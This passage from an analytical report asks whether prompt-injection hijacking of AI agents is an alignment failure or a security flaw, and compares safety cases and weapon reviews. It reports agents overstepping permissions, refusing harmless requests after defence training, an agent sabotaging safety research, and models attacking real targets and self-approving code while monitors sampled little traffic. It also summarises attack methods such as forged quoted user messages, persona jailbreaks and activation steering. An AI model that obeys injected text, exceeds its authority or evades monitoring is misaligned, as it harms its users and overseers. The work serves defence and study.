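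Copies of a model also share their weaknesses, whereas a trick that fools one clerk may not fool the next. Even models from different companies can fall for the same attack. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) used an automated attacker to write emails that would make an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 send messages without its user's permission. When they tried the best emails unchanged on other models, the emails succeeded 63.3 per cent of the time against GPT-5.4, 89.3 per cent against GPT-5.2 and 92.6 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro.

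A gullible model is much more dangerous than a gullible clerk because every copy of the model shares the same weaknesses, but those weaknesses are not evidence of bad motives. If the same letter fooled every clerk in a firm, an investigator would probably look at the firm's payment procedures before questioning the clerks' loyalty.

### Information the model may not have

A hijacked model is easiest to excuse when nothing in the text it read could have revealed the attack. Li and Zhao, who proposed the "action alignment" standard, argue that language models are always in roughly this position. They say disinformation is equally harmful whoever asks for it, so a developer can label examples and train a model not to produce it. But a command to delete user 7731 may be fine if an administrator gave it and harmful if it came from a stranger's document. Whether the action is harmful depends on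 what authority the user granted and where the instruction came from. Li and Zhao hold that neither fact is in the text the model reads, so no training on that text can teach the model to act safely. They conclude that a separate mechanism with access to the user's permissions must check each action.

If Li and Zhao are right, a hijacked model makes a mistake because it had no access to certain facts, so the hijacking is not misalignment in Shah and colleagues' sense. Li and Zhao's evidence comes from three earlier studies that they co-wrote, and the original results support the argument less well than the summary in their paper suggests.

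In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what models learn when developers train them to reject injections. They gave small open models two harmless exam questions in a single prompt. On one set of questions, the original Llama 3 refused to answer the second question 4 per cent of the time. After training with a defence called StruQ, it refused the second question 90 per cent of the time, but the first only 6 per cent. It had apparently learned to reject whatever came late in a prompt, which is where attacks tended to appear in its training data. Inserting a single word common in attacks also raised refusals of harmless requests by up to 50 per cent. These are the worst cases; with SecAlign, another defence, Llama 3 refused the second question 34 per cent of the time.

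In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), Li and Zhao gave similarly trained models 97 multi-step tasks. Models with StruQ or SecAlign failed at the first step, before reading any outside content, in 47 to 77 per cent of tasks, compared with about 3 per cent for the original models. With SecAlign, the share of tasks that ran out of time rose from 13 to 36 per cent for Llama 3 and from 50 to 99 per cent for Mistral. Li and Zhao later describe a rise from 13 per cent to as high as 99 per cent, but this combines figures from different models. Models could also recover from a failed first step. Llama 3 with StruQ failed at the first step in 77 per cent of tasks but still completed 80 per cent, not far below the original model's 87 per cent.

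Li and Zhao claim that this training can make a model easier to attack. In their example, the original model refused a request to delete a user's account that was disguised as a routine software test, but the StruQ version obeyed. Attacks with this kind of disguise worked 78 per cent of the time on the StruQ version and 22 per cent on the original. But the researchers had chosen 160 of the 289 attacks in the test set because original models refused them and defended models did not, and the other 129 because they got past several defended models. Any defence would look bad on such a set. *The Autonomy Tax* acknowledges that the set is meant for studying kinds of failure and not for estimating overall performance, but Li and Zhao later cite the 78 per cent in their argument without that warning.

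In the same study, Meta's own version of SecAlign completed 86 per cent of the tasks, so training against injection need not ruin a model. This version also has a special label for text from untrusted sources, which supplies some of the information that Li and Zhao consider missing. They object that a developer would have to know which text was malicious before labelling it. That seems wrong for an agent that reads email, because software can label everything from the inbox as untrusted without judging whether any of it is malicious. When the researchers labelled all tool results this way, the model completed 90 per cent of the tasks.

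The label helped only modestly against attacks. In a separate test, it raised the share of attacks that the model refused from 68.0 to 79.6 per cent, which was no better than the original model. But all these models had only seven or eight billion parameters. Claude Fable 5.1's strong results against saved attacks suggest that a developer can make a model much more resistant than these experiments imply.

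The third study, *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested ten larger models with no attacker involved. It gave each model a request, a document setting out what the task permitted, and a full list of tools. Depending on the model, 44 to 61 per cent of responses included a tool outside the smallest set that would have done the job, which is a strict standard for excessive tool use.

Li and Zhao cite the study as evidence that models exceed their authority because they cannot see its limits. But Li and colleagues point out that the document stated the limits plainly and the models treated them as advice. A model that exceeds a limit it has read does not lack information, so this finding seems to count more against the model's alignment than Li and Zhao's explanation does.

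Two other figures that Li and Zhao take from *FORTIS* need qualification. They write that models kept to the least authority they needed from start to finish in under 15 per cent of requests. This is an estimate, made by multiplying success rates from two separate sets of requests. The best model's rates were 54.8 and 26.1 per cent. They also write that models abstained in under 1.5 per cent of cases, but this holds for only six of the ten models. GPT-5.4 took no usable action in 23 per cent of cases.

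Chat software gives a model some information about the source of an instruction by wrapping each piece of text in tags that mark its role, for example as a user's message. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) wrapped identical passages in five different tags and trained probes to detect which role a model had assigned to the text. Because the words were the same each time, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. When a text's style conflicted with its tag, the style had more influence on the role the model assigned. Injected text that imitated another role was represented inside the model as having that role, and gained its privileges.

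So the model receives the label but does not reliably use it. Mistaking a stranger's text for the principal's is a failure of competence. This supports treating many hijackings as security flaws, though not for the reason Li and Zhao give.

In the invoice case, the firm's instructions are part of the input, and the software can identify the email as coming from the inbox. The missing fact is whether the sender is the supplier. Li and Zhao's argument therefore excuses an assistant that is deceived by a convincing lie about a bank account, but not one that obeys a hidden command.

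### An attacker who can always supply a reason

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that false claims will become the main problem as models get better at ignoring crude commands. They consider it too narrow to view prompt injection as instructions hidden in data, as is usual. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and state that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no illicit command, so the agent has to judge whether the approval is real. If it ignored all such claims, it would also ignore real approvals.

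They analyse these cases with contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. According to this theory, it is appropriate to pass on information when doing so fits the norms of the setting. A doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist, for example, but not to the patient's employer. Each norm has five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend from sharing information to taking actions:

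- **Sender:** who the request comes from. The invoice appears to come from the supplier.
- **Receiver:** who gets the result of the action, in this case whoever owns the bank account.
- **Subject:** whose data or interests are at stake. Here it is mainly the firm, whose money the assistant is spending.
- **Information type:** what data or action the request is for, here a payment.
- **Transmission principle:** the authority or conditions that make the action acceptable, such as the firm's standing instruction to pay invoices that match an order.

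An attacker can lie about any of these in a way that would make the action appropriate if the lie were true. The stranger lies about the sender by posing as the supplier. An attacker can also try to change the agent's judgement of what is right, for example by writing that an important client will leave unless somebody confirms a meeting immediately. The agent cannot tell from the text whether this is true. A rule strict enough to block every such attack would also block some honest requests.

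Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe this as an informal argument, but they also prove a narrower result. Imagine two situations that look identical to the agent. In one of them the action is appropriate, and in the other an attacker has faked the same appearance. Let *p* be the probability that the agent acts. Since it has the same information both times, *p* must be the same in both situations. The agent wrongly acts in the faked situation with probability *p*, and wrongly holds back in the honest one with probability 1 − *p*. These add up to one:

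*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of one half or more. How much this matters depends on how often such pairs of situations occur. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem does not establish how often they do, because a check can make the two situations distinguishable. For example, the assistant can tell a fake invoice from a real one if it can have someone phone the supplier on a number already in the firm's records. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect the problem to persist because attackers can keep inventing new contexts, while each check covers only some of them.

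The result is most serious for an agent that has to act immediately and alone. The firm can also choose which error it prefers. Holding back a genuine payment may delay it by a day, while sending a fraudulent one may cost 5,000 dollars, so the assistant should usually hold back when it is unsure.

When two situations are indistinguishable, even a perfectly loyal agent would make one of these errors, so the error isn't evidence of misalignment. This is probably the best argument for treating some hijackings purely as security flaws. But the argument doesn't apply to failures on easy inputs, where the agent had all the information it needed. Many failures in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's own experiments look like this.

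One experiment used 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the emails in each pair identical except for one clause. In one version, the sender falsely claimed that the recipient's assistant already had permission to send a reply. In the other, the sender only remarked that an automated reply would be fine, or something similar. The assistant received the emails after its user had asked it either to summarise the inbox or to reply. When the user wanted only a summary, the assistant should have sent nothing. The researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B and SecAlign-70B, a version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection. The table shows how often each sent a reply.

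| Model | Summary requested, neutral email | Summary requested, email claims permission | Reply requested, neutral email | Reply requested, email claims permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

When the email claimed permission that the user had not given, SecAlign-70B replied 88.2 per cent of the time and the original model 54.0 per cent. The training meant to protect the model apparently made it worse at this task. But the false claim raised the rates by only three or four percentage points, so both models often sent replies that their user had not requested even without it.

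This experiment is weak evidence for the impossibility argument, because the models could see the user's request and no clever deception was needed. Their behavior is also partly excusable, since their instructions allowed them to act without a specific request when appropriate, and acknowledging an email usually does little harm.

SecAlign-70B also did worse than the original model at reporting attacks. Both models were asked to summarise emails containing 4,300 cruder injections, which people had written for a public contest, and to flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email, but the original flagged 90 per cent of the injections and SecAlign-70B flagged only 55 per cent.

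Another experiment had no attacker. In each of 100 email threads, a colleague asked the assistant to do one thing within its authority, such as updating a tracker, and one thing outside it, such as confirming a commitment to another company. GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorised message in 65 per cent of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the user added that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models. Such large differences between models on the same emails suggest that the failures were avoidable.

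Some failures do come from missing information. In a third experiment, a user gave the assistant a job in general terms, and someone later asked it to do something outside that job. Sonnet 4.6 complied 30 per cent of the time when it had seen no earlier requests, but only 7 per cent after handling some legitimate ones. GPT-5.4's compliance rate fell less, from 36 to 25 per cent.

Developers can sometimes train away an easy failure. The Decoder describes an attack that OpenAI discovered against its own browsing agent. A user asked for an out-of-office message, but the agent followed an instruction planted in the inbox and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. After an update that included further training, the agent noticed the attack and asked the user what to do.

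### Separate causes, separate remedies

Developers can also limit hijacking without changing what a model is trying to do. OpenAI notes that an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and an agent capability that is dangerous in the wrong context. One of its safeguards, Safe Url, detects when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, then either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

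Such a safeguard would do little about a model that secretly does poor work, as GPT-6 Astra did on safety research. To fix that, a developer has to find out what in the model's training caused the behaviour.

A single score for alignment and resistance to hijacking could be misleading. Suppose a certifier gives one model 100 points for its behaviour when nobody is attacking it and 60 for resisting hijacking, and gives another model 60 and 100. Both average 80. A firm could make the first model fairly safe by restricting its payment tool, but it might never notice that the second was doing its work badly. Li and Zhao also want separate scores, for competence, restraint and resistance, because they argue that a method that raises one score by lowering another is not an improvement.

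This is a good argument for separate scores, but it does not settle whether hijacking is an alignment failure. A doctor reports blood pressure and eyesight separately, though both are part of a patient's health. The remedies also overlap. A limit on an assistant's payments restricts both what it could steal if it were disloyal and what a stranger could steal by hijacking it.

West and Aydin (2024) suggest in an opinion article, *The AI Alignment Paradox*, that progress on alignment may make models easier to subvert. They argue that a model has to learn what is bad in order to avoid it, and that the more sharply training separates good from bad inside the model, the easier it may be for an attacker to swap them. They describe three ways an attacker could make this swap.

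An attacker with access to a model's internal workings could alter them directly. West and Aydin use the example of a question that a model could answer neutrally or with a pro-Putin slant. Let *v*(*x*) be the model's internal state just before a neutral answer to a question *x*, and *v*⁺(*x*) its state before a slanted one. Researchers have found that the difference is often close to a fixed vector *c*, whatever the question:

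*v*⁺(*x*) ≈ *v*(*x*) + *c*

Adding *c* to the model's state therefore pushes its answers towards the slant. West and Aydin expect this to work better on a well-aligned model, because the two kinds of state are further apart.

An attacker without such access could use a jailbreak, for instance by persuading the model to adopt a persona with opposite values. Or the attacker could edit the model's output. West and Aydin report that ChatGPT refused to rewrite a sentence to justify Russia's attack on Ukraine, but did rewrite a justification as a neutral sentence. An attacker could collect many such pairs and train a second model to turn neutral sentences into justifications.

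If the paradox held generally, alignment and resistance to subversion would have to be different properties, and a score that combined them could penalise a developer for improving alignment. But only the jailbreak resembles hijacking, because the other two methods do not work through the model's inputs. The stranger in the invoice case also only has to get the assistant to pay the wrong account, which does not require reversing its values.

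West and Aydin sketch these examples but don't measure how vulnerability changes as alignment improves. Anthropic's models have tended to become both better aligned and harder to hijack over time, which is some evidence against a strong trade-off. The paradox also depends on what "aligned" means. West and Aydin describe a well-aligned system as one that does only good, and by that standard a model that attackers can easily hijack was never well aligned. Their claim makes more sense if "aligned" describes a model's default behaviour.

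### Obedience and impersonation

The need to correct a model conflicts more directly with protecting it from hijacking. A user may change their mind, a firm may tighten a limit, and a developer may need to stop a model that is behaving badly. A model that resisted such orders could be dangerous even if it were hard to hijack. But whatever makes a model accept an order from its principal also helps anyone who can convincingly impersonate that principal. Some vulnerability to hijacking may therefore be unavoidable in an obedient model, and many people want an aligned model to be obedient. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem applies here too. If a real order to stop and a forged one look identical, the model has to treat them the same way.

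Their automated attacker exploited this. The attacker and the assistant it targeted were both built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 150 scenarios, the user had asked the assistant only to read email, and the attacker tried to make it send an email. Another model judged each failed attempt and advised the attacker, for up to 15 rounds in each of three runs. The unimproved emails had worked 0.67 per cent of the time. The attacker's first email worked 61.4 per cent of the time, and the attacker eventually succeeded in 96.7 per cent of cases.

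Most often, the attacker forged an earlier message from the user and quoted it below its own. The researchers had recommended this method, so its frequent use is not surprising, but it was very effective. In one case, the assistant recognised a plain claim of permission as a prompt injection, but when the same claim appeared in a forged quotation, it concluded that the user had "explicitly stated" it. Some forged messages were dated after a restriction the user had set, so the user seemed to have changed their mind.

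But an obedient model does not have to accept such messages. It owes obedience to the user, and the quotation arrived in an email from somebody else. OpenAI's Model Spec gives quoted text no authority by default. A model could accept every correction the user types in the chat and none that appears in an email. Users would lose little, because those who really change their minds can say so in the chat. The assistant could have used this distinction but did not. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* found that style outweighs tags, which suggests one reason why.

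Hardy's capabilities suggest a way to reduce the conflict, because they tie authority to a token, not to wording. A digital signature could do the same for instructions, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian mention cryptographic proof of a sender's identity as one possible check. If software accepted changes to the assistant's instructions only when the firm had signed them, the assistant could obey the firm completely without obeying forgeries.

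An attacker who stole the signing key could still give the assistant orders. The assistant would be behaving as an obedient assistant should if it followed them, so the theft would be a security problem for the firm and wouldn't count against the assistant's alignment. The stranger who sent the invoice, however, was able to give the assistant orders without the key.

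## How do safety cases treat a system that an attacker can subvert?

Engineers who approve reactors or medical devices set out their reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) lists military systems, offshore oil, railways and nuclear power as fields that require one. A safety case for the invoice assistant would cover the model, its payment tool, the firm's inbox and the 5,000-dollar limit.

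### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim in a safety case is a statement about the system that could be false, for example that a hospital's infusion pump will never deliver more than the prescribed dose. The evidence might be test results, inspection records or design documents, and the argument explains why it supports the claim. A broad claim usually rests on narrower ones. The claim that the pump is safe on a ward might rest on claims that its design is sound, that the pump supplied is the same as the one tested, and that the nurses know how to use it. Each of these needs evidence or still narrower claims to support it.

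In a safety case, engineers can argue from how the system behaves, its compliance with a standard, or the weaknesses they have looked for and dealt with, or combine all three. A claim that a model is aligned is an argument from behaviour, while hijacking tends to come up when somebody looks for weaknesses.

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt some step in a safety case. If the claim is that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, a defeater might be that there could be unexpected turbulence higher up. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers record defeaters inconsistently and often leave out the reasoning behind them. They propose a standard card for each defeater that lists the claim under challenge, the source of the challenge, the assumptions behind it, its severity and where it applies. The card also records what the engineers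 did about it, what risk remains, and whether the defeater is open, mitigated or residual.

One example card concerns a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight. The safety case is based on the claim that the drone reliably detects all nearby airborne hazards using radar, a camera and the signals that other aircraft broadcast. This depends on the sensors backing each other up. But in glare or partial cloud the sensors sometimes disagreed, and the drone alternated between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. If the sensors were badly calibrated, combining their readings made their shared errors worse. The problem appeared in 15 of 100 test missions. The proposed remedy stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but it is not available on all airframes. The card therefore lists a remaining risk of missed aircraft, which the operator must handle with cautious alerts and emergency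 procedures such as a quick descent.

Gohar and colleagues complain that many published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work". "Unless someone hijacks the model" would be nearly as vague. A useful defeater for the invoice assistant would state who can send it which inputs, and what it might do in response. Gohar and colleagues also warn that a developer can make a weak case look thorough by listing many minor defeaters and leaving out the serious ones.

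### Adding an attacker

Safety engineers traditionally tried to stop a system from harming its surroundings, while security engineers defended it against attack. The two groups had separate standards and regulators. Safety engineers could often assume that nobody would attack their systems, because these ran on specialised hardware and software or had no connection to outside networks. In a 2013 paper subtitled "If it's not secure, it's not safe", Bloomfield and colleagues argued that this assumption was no longer acceptable. Safety systems now used ordinary commercial parts and networks, and their supposed isolation from the outside world was often a myth. The first reported cyber-attack on an industrial safety system, the kind that shuts a plant down when something goes wrong, has since strengthened their argument.

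One paper examines, claim by claim, how an attacker affects an outline safety case for a device such as an infusion pump. The hazards stay the same, because an overdose is just as harmful whether a fault or a person causes it. But the original case's estimate of how likely an accident is rests on the assumption that nobody wants one.

| Claim in the original case | What changes with an attacker |
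|---|---|
| The device delivers its service safely | The case must state who might attack and with what resources. It must also show that the device keeps sensitive information secret and does not help anyone attack it or other systems |
| The device will stay safe in future | The original covers harmless events such as failed components. The new case must also cover malicious events, and attackers who become more capable over the device's lifetime |
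| Staff have configured the device correctly | The wording can stay, but the evidence must cover access to the configuration tools and independent checks |
| The device supplied is equivalent to the one tested | The wording can stay, but the supply chain needs much closer scrutiny |
| Engineers have dealt with weaknesses and hazards | The case must also consider attacks on its own evidence, such as a testing tool that deliberately hides what it finds |

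The damage is greatest where an argument relies on several safeguards failing independently. Engineers call the use of several barriers defence in depth, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that security problems are likely to undermine the barriers' independence. A simple calculation shows how. Suppose the invoice assistant wrongly accepts one bad invoice in 100, and the firm adds a second program that reviews every payment and also misses one in 100. The chance that a bad invoice gets past both is

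P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

If the two programs fail at random and independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, which means one bad invoice in 10,000. The firm might reasonably accept that.

A fraudster can raise both probabilities in the calculation. The first 0.01 is an average over the bad invoices in the firm's tests, but the fraudster chooses which invoice to send. If the assistant always accepts one kind, the fraudster can send only that kind, and the first probability rises to nearly 1. The second 0.01 is valid only if fooling the assistant makes it no easier to fool the reviewer. If the two programs run on the same model, they share its weaknesses, so this probability may also be close to 1. Using different models would help, but the fraudster could still search for an invoice that both accept, then send it again and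 again. The firm's tests may therefore measure the risk from accidental errors accurately but provide almost no information about the risk from fraud.

The drone's sensors failed together by accident, because of glare, but an attacker can deliberately look for such a shared weakness. Guidance from the University of York describes how false data sent to the part of an autonomous vehicle that sets its speed could make the vehicle hit an obstacle even when its sensors have correctly detected it. False data could also make a safety feature dangerous by triggering the emergency brake in the middle of a junction.

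Adding security to a safety case can also create conflicts. A login screen on an infusion pump keeps strangers out but may delay a nurse in an emergency. Bloomfield and colleagues expected engineers to struggle to show that security risks were as low as reasonably practicable, a common standard in safety regulation. SISWG's *Security Informed Safety* (2025), guidance from a working group of safety and security engineers, reports that there is still little advice on how to structure an argument that covers both safety and security.

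### The argument that a model is trustworthy

AI researchers began adapting safety cases to advanced models in about 2024. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a developer could use, roughly in the order in which more powerful systems would require them:

- **Inability:** the system is not capable of causing a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** the system is not capable of causing a catastrophe given the measures around it.
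- **Trustworthiness:** the system could do substantial harm but behaves well anyway.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers assert that the system is safe.

These arguments are about catastrophe, but smaller versions apply to the invoice assistant. The firm could argue that the assistant has no access to money (inability), that the payment software blocks bad payments (control), that the assistant would not make a bad payment (trustworthiness), or that another model has rated it safe (deference).

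An attacker threatens these arguments to different degrees. The inability argument holds as long as the developer has measured the model's abilities properly, because a malicious email cannot make an assistant use a payment tool it does not have. The control argument holds if the control measures work regardless of how the model behaves. The deference argument relies on an AI adviser, which may itself be open to hijacking. The trustworthiness argument is the most exposed because it relies directly on how the model chooses to act, which hijacking changes.

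*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which is about AI systems that might manipulate people, describes the argument from trustworthiness more exactly. The developer argues that the system could carry out a harmful plan but will not, because it reliably behaves as intended under the deployment conditions specified in the safety case. The developer supports this by showing that harmful behaviour would be inconsistent with the system's goals, training or core alignment properties.

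If the deployment conditions specify that only trusted employees write what the model reads, the safety case does not cover hijacking by email, but it also does not cover any firm that connects the model to an inbox. If the conditions include email from strangers, the claim that the model "reliably behaves as intended" has to be true for hostile emails too. The developer would then need evidence from attacks as well as evidence about the model's goals, because a lie about a bank account may mislead a model with good goals. So a trustworthiness argument for the invoice assistant has to establish both intent alignment and robustness, whatever the developer means by "aligned".

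Developers expect to need the argument most exposed to hijacking more often. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early cases would rely on inability, and that models would eventually become too capable for this argument to hold. It found that the other three kinds of argument did not yet have well-established methods. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* expects control arguments to fail too once systems are comparable to human experts, because testers could no longer be confident that they had tried everything the system might try.

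Part of that prediction has come true. In its *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions under consideration. The company therefore could not rule out any of the dangers it listed based on the model's limited access alone.

### Manipulated inputs in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports are among the closest published equivalents to safety cases for current models. The company has changed its definition of the relevant risk several times, and none of the definitions makes it obvious where hijacking belongs.

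In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic excluded threats in which intentional harmful actions by humans play a central role. This appears to rule out hijacking, which always involves such an action. In February 2026, Anthropic considered an AI system acting autonomously inside a powerful organisation, and included cases where the system makes "more innocent mistakes" when the stakes are high. In the April update, Anthropic covered any action contrary to Claude's constitution, even if the model did not intend to increase the risk, but excluded "honest mistakes" and intentional misuse.

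Neither of the 2026 definitions mentions an outsider who deceives the model, so they don't fully settle the invoice case. An assistant that believes a lie about a bank account has made an honest mistake. The February definition might include such a mistake if the stakes were high enough, but the April definition would not. An assistant that obeys a hidden command has acted against the constitution, which seems to bring it within the April definition. But a person intended the harm, so one could also call this case misuse and exclude it.

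Anthropic discusses some manipulated inputs in these reports. The February report mentions users who give Claude a false conversation history, in which it seems to have already agreed to help with something harmful, in the hope that it will continue. Anthropic calls this misuse. The same report discusses jailbreaks in a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, and also treats them as something a malicious user does.

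Manipulated training data is treated differently from injected instructions. An attacker might slip examples into the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden tendency to misbehave when a certain trigger appears, and the April update gives this as an example of misalignment. An outsider's interference can therefore count as misalignment if it enters through the training data, even though the trigger may later arrive in an ordinary email. The distinction makes sense because poisoned data changes the model itself and an injected instruction does not. By August, Anthropic had made a separate claim about "deliberately engineered misalignment", rating the risk as low.

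*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary on Anthropic's report, describes how prompt injection could be a possible route to biological weapons. Some customers' agents are exempt from Anthropic's filters on dangerous biology, and an attacker might hijack one with broad internet access and use it to work on a weapon. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anybody would get meaningful help this way. It argues partly that anyone who could reliably hijack agents for long pieces of work would already have a strong financial reason to do so, because they could get ordinary computing work done for free. No large operation of this kind seems to have succeeded, which suggests that it is hard to do.

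This argument properly answers a defeater because it addresses a particular attacker with a particular aim. But it depends on nobody having run such an operation unnoticed, and it applies only to attackers who need a great deal of work from the agents they hijack. A developer could not reuse it in a safety case for the assistant, because an invoice fraudster needs only one payment and criminals are already sending the emails.

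In these reports on catastrophic risk, Anthropic treats hijacking mainly as a form of misuse, and considers it in detail for a specific catastrophe. Elsewhere, it lists prompt injection under security research, along with attacks on an agent's stored memory and on the supply chain for its tools. Separating hijacking from misalignment is understandable in these reports, since most hijackings won't cause a catastrophe. But it becomes a problem if an outsider could hijack a model to cause one of the catastrophes covered in the misalignment chapter.

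Suppose a Claude agent helping with safety research inside Anthropic reads a web page where someone has planted an instruction to weaken a test. If the agent complies, the result is the same as if it had sabotaged the test for its own reasons. In the April update, Anthropic estimates the risk of sabotage in two parts, the chance that the model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds. The first estimate rests on evidence such as alignment tests and Anthropic's experience with earlier models. That evidence is a much weaker guide to how often the model would attempt sabotage when an outsider is trying to cause it.

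Anthropic also argues in the update that some accidental kinds of misalignment are unlikely to be very harmful, because they would have to occur in a situation that happened to offer a good opportunity to do damage. The company expects this combination to be rare, though possible. As with the two invoice checks, the argument is reasonable if the combination occurs by chance but weaker if an attacker can arrange it.

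Monitoring could catch a sabotaged test whatever the cause, if it covers the relevant activity. The August commentary describes a worrying gap in coverage. The UK's AI Security Institute had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models, with safeguards removed and internet access allowed. In ten runs, models acted against real targets on the internet, and Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account to approve its own change. No outsider had hijacked the models. According to the commentary, Anthropic's monitors sampled only 0.2 per cent of the category of traffic in which these incidents occurred. A hijacked agent working in the same category would probably have escaped notice too.

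A safety case also needs critics who are free to raise defeaters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August argument for METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. Reviewers who work only from a report can notice that a threat is missing from the argument, but they cannot test whether the safeguards work as described.

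### A fragment for the invoice assistant

A small part of a safety case for the invoice assistant shows what it would take to address the risk of hijacking. At the firm, the assistant reads email from anybody and pays invoices of up to 5,000 dollars. The threat model is a fraudster who can send any number of emails and buy a copy of the assistant to practise on, but has no access to the firm's accounts and no accomplice at the firm.

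The salesman might claim that the assistant will not make unauthorised payments, because it is aligned. The evidence is months of correct payments and a good score in a behavioural audit. The argument is that a model trying to do what the firm wants would not send the firm's money to a stranger.

The defeater is that a fraudster could use an email to make the assistant send an unauthorised payment, either by lying about a supplier's account or by giving it a hidden command. Someone who thinks that a hijackable model is not aligned will reject the salesman's premise that the model is aligned, while someone who thinks that hijacking is purely a security flaw will accept the premise but say that the conclusion does not follow, because an aligned model can still make unauthorised payments. Both have to reject the argument.

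The salesman could respond with evidence that the model resists injection. This would help, but persistent attackers often succeed where a single attempt fails, so the claim would have to weaken from "will not" to "rarely will, against these attackers". The firm might accept that for payments of this size, but it would still need to update the evidence whenever the developer released a new model or somebody invented a better attack.

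The firm can avoid most of this by claiming instead that *payments go only to accounts that a person has approved*. The argument is that the payment software rejects any account that is not on a list, the assistant cannot change the list, and the assistant has no other way to send money. The firm can test the first part by replacing the model with a simple program that orders payments to thousands of unlisted accounts. If the software rejects them all, it does not matter how persuasive a fraudster's email is, because even a completely hijacked assistant could do no more than send such orders. The evidence also remains valid if the firm switches models.

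In the terms that Clymer and colleagues use, the firm has replaced a trustworthiness argument with a control argument. It still has to deal with some defeaters:

| Defeater | Answer | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The hijacked assistant adds the fraudster's account to the list | Only employees can edit the list, with logins that the assistant cannot use | The fraudster steals an employee's login |
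| An employee approves the account because the assistant's summary describes it as genuine | The employee must phone the supplier on a number that did not come from the email | The employee skips the call |
| The assistant sends money by another route, such as a refund tool | The firm removes its access to every other payment tool | Somebody connects a new tool later |
| The hijacked assistant pays an approved supplier twice, or too much | The software checks each payment against an order that the assistant cannot edit | The order itself is wrong |

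The second defeater is probably the most serious in practice. If employees approve whatever the assistant recommends, a person has technically approved every account, so the claim is true but useless. The firm could check for this by sending its own fake requests and counting how many employees make the call. The last defeater does not contradict the claim, since the money goes to an approved account. It matters because the firm wants to know that its money is safe, and the claim about accounts supports only part of that. The claim also doesn't rule out a hijacked assistant leaking the firm's invoices, so the case would need a separate claim about confidentiality, as the case for Bloomfield's pump did.

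This protection takes an employee's time only when a supplier is new or changes its account. Invoices from existing suppliers can still go through automatically. Someone at the firm also has to accept the risks in the last column.

Other jobs have no such check. If the firm used the same model to draft contracts or write software, a hijacked assistant could insert a harmful clause or a security hole, and a list of approved accounts wouldn't catch it. The safety case would have to rely on careful human review, or on evidence of how the model behaves when it reads hostile text. Even if the developer classed hijacking as a security problem and left it out of its alignment claims, the firm would still have to answer the defeater in its safety case, because the contract or software would be just as dangerous.

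## How do weapon reviews treat a system that an enemy can subvert?

Armed forces have always expected an enemy to interfere with their weapons. Before they use a new weapon, they may have lawyers examine whether using it would break international law, while engineers and officials examine whether it works well enough. A weapon that an enemy can subvert may still pass the legal review, which mainly concerns how a state's own forces expect to use it. The engineering review is stricter, at least on paper, and treats subversion as one kind of failure among others.

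### Normal use and misuse

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons. A state that studies, develops or acquires one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that the review aims to prevent the use of weapons that are always unlawful and restrict the use of those that are sometimes unlawful. Poison is always unlawful, as is any weapon too imprecise to avoid indiscriminate damage.

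The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty, edited by Yves Sandoz, Christophe Swinarski and Bruno Zimmermann, limits the review to a weapon's "normal or expected use". A state does not have to analyse every possible misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon in a way that the law prohibits. Without this limit, "some circumstances" would literally cover every weapon, even an accurate rifle, because a soldier can aim it at a civilian. Shooting the civilian would be unlawful, but it would not make the rifle an unlawful weapon.

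Facing an enemy who interferes is part of a weapon's normal use. Likewise, the firm used the invoice assistant as intended, to read email from outsiders, some of whom are dishonest. One could object that the assistant's normal use is paying genuine invoices, and that fraud is a misuse for which nobody should blame the assistant. But the commentary's example of misuse is an armed force that deliberately turns its own precise weapon on civilians, and the firm did nothing like that.

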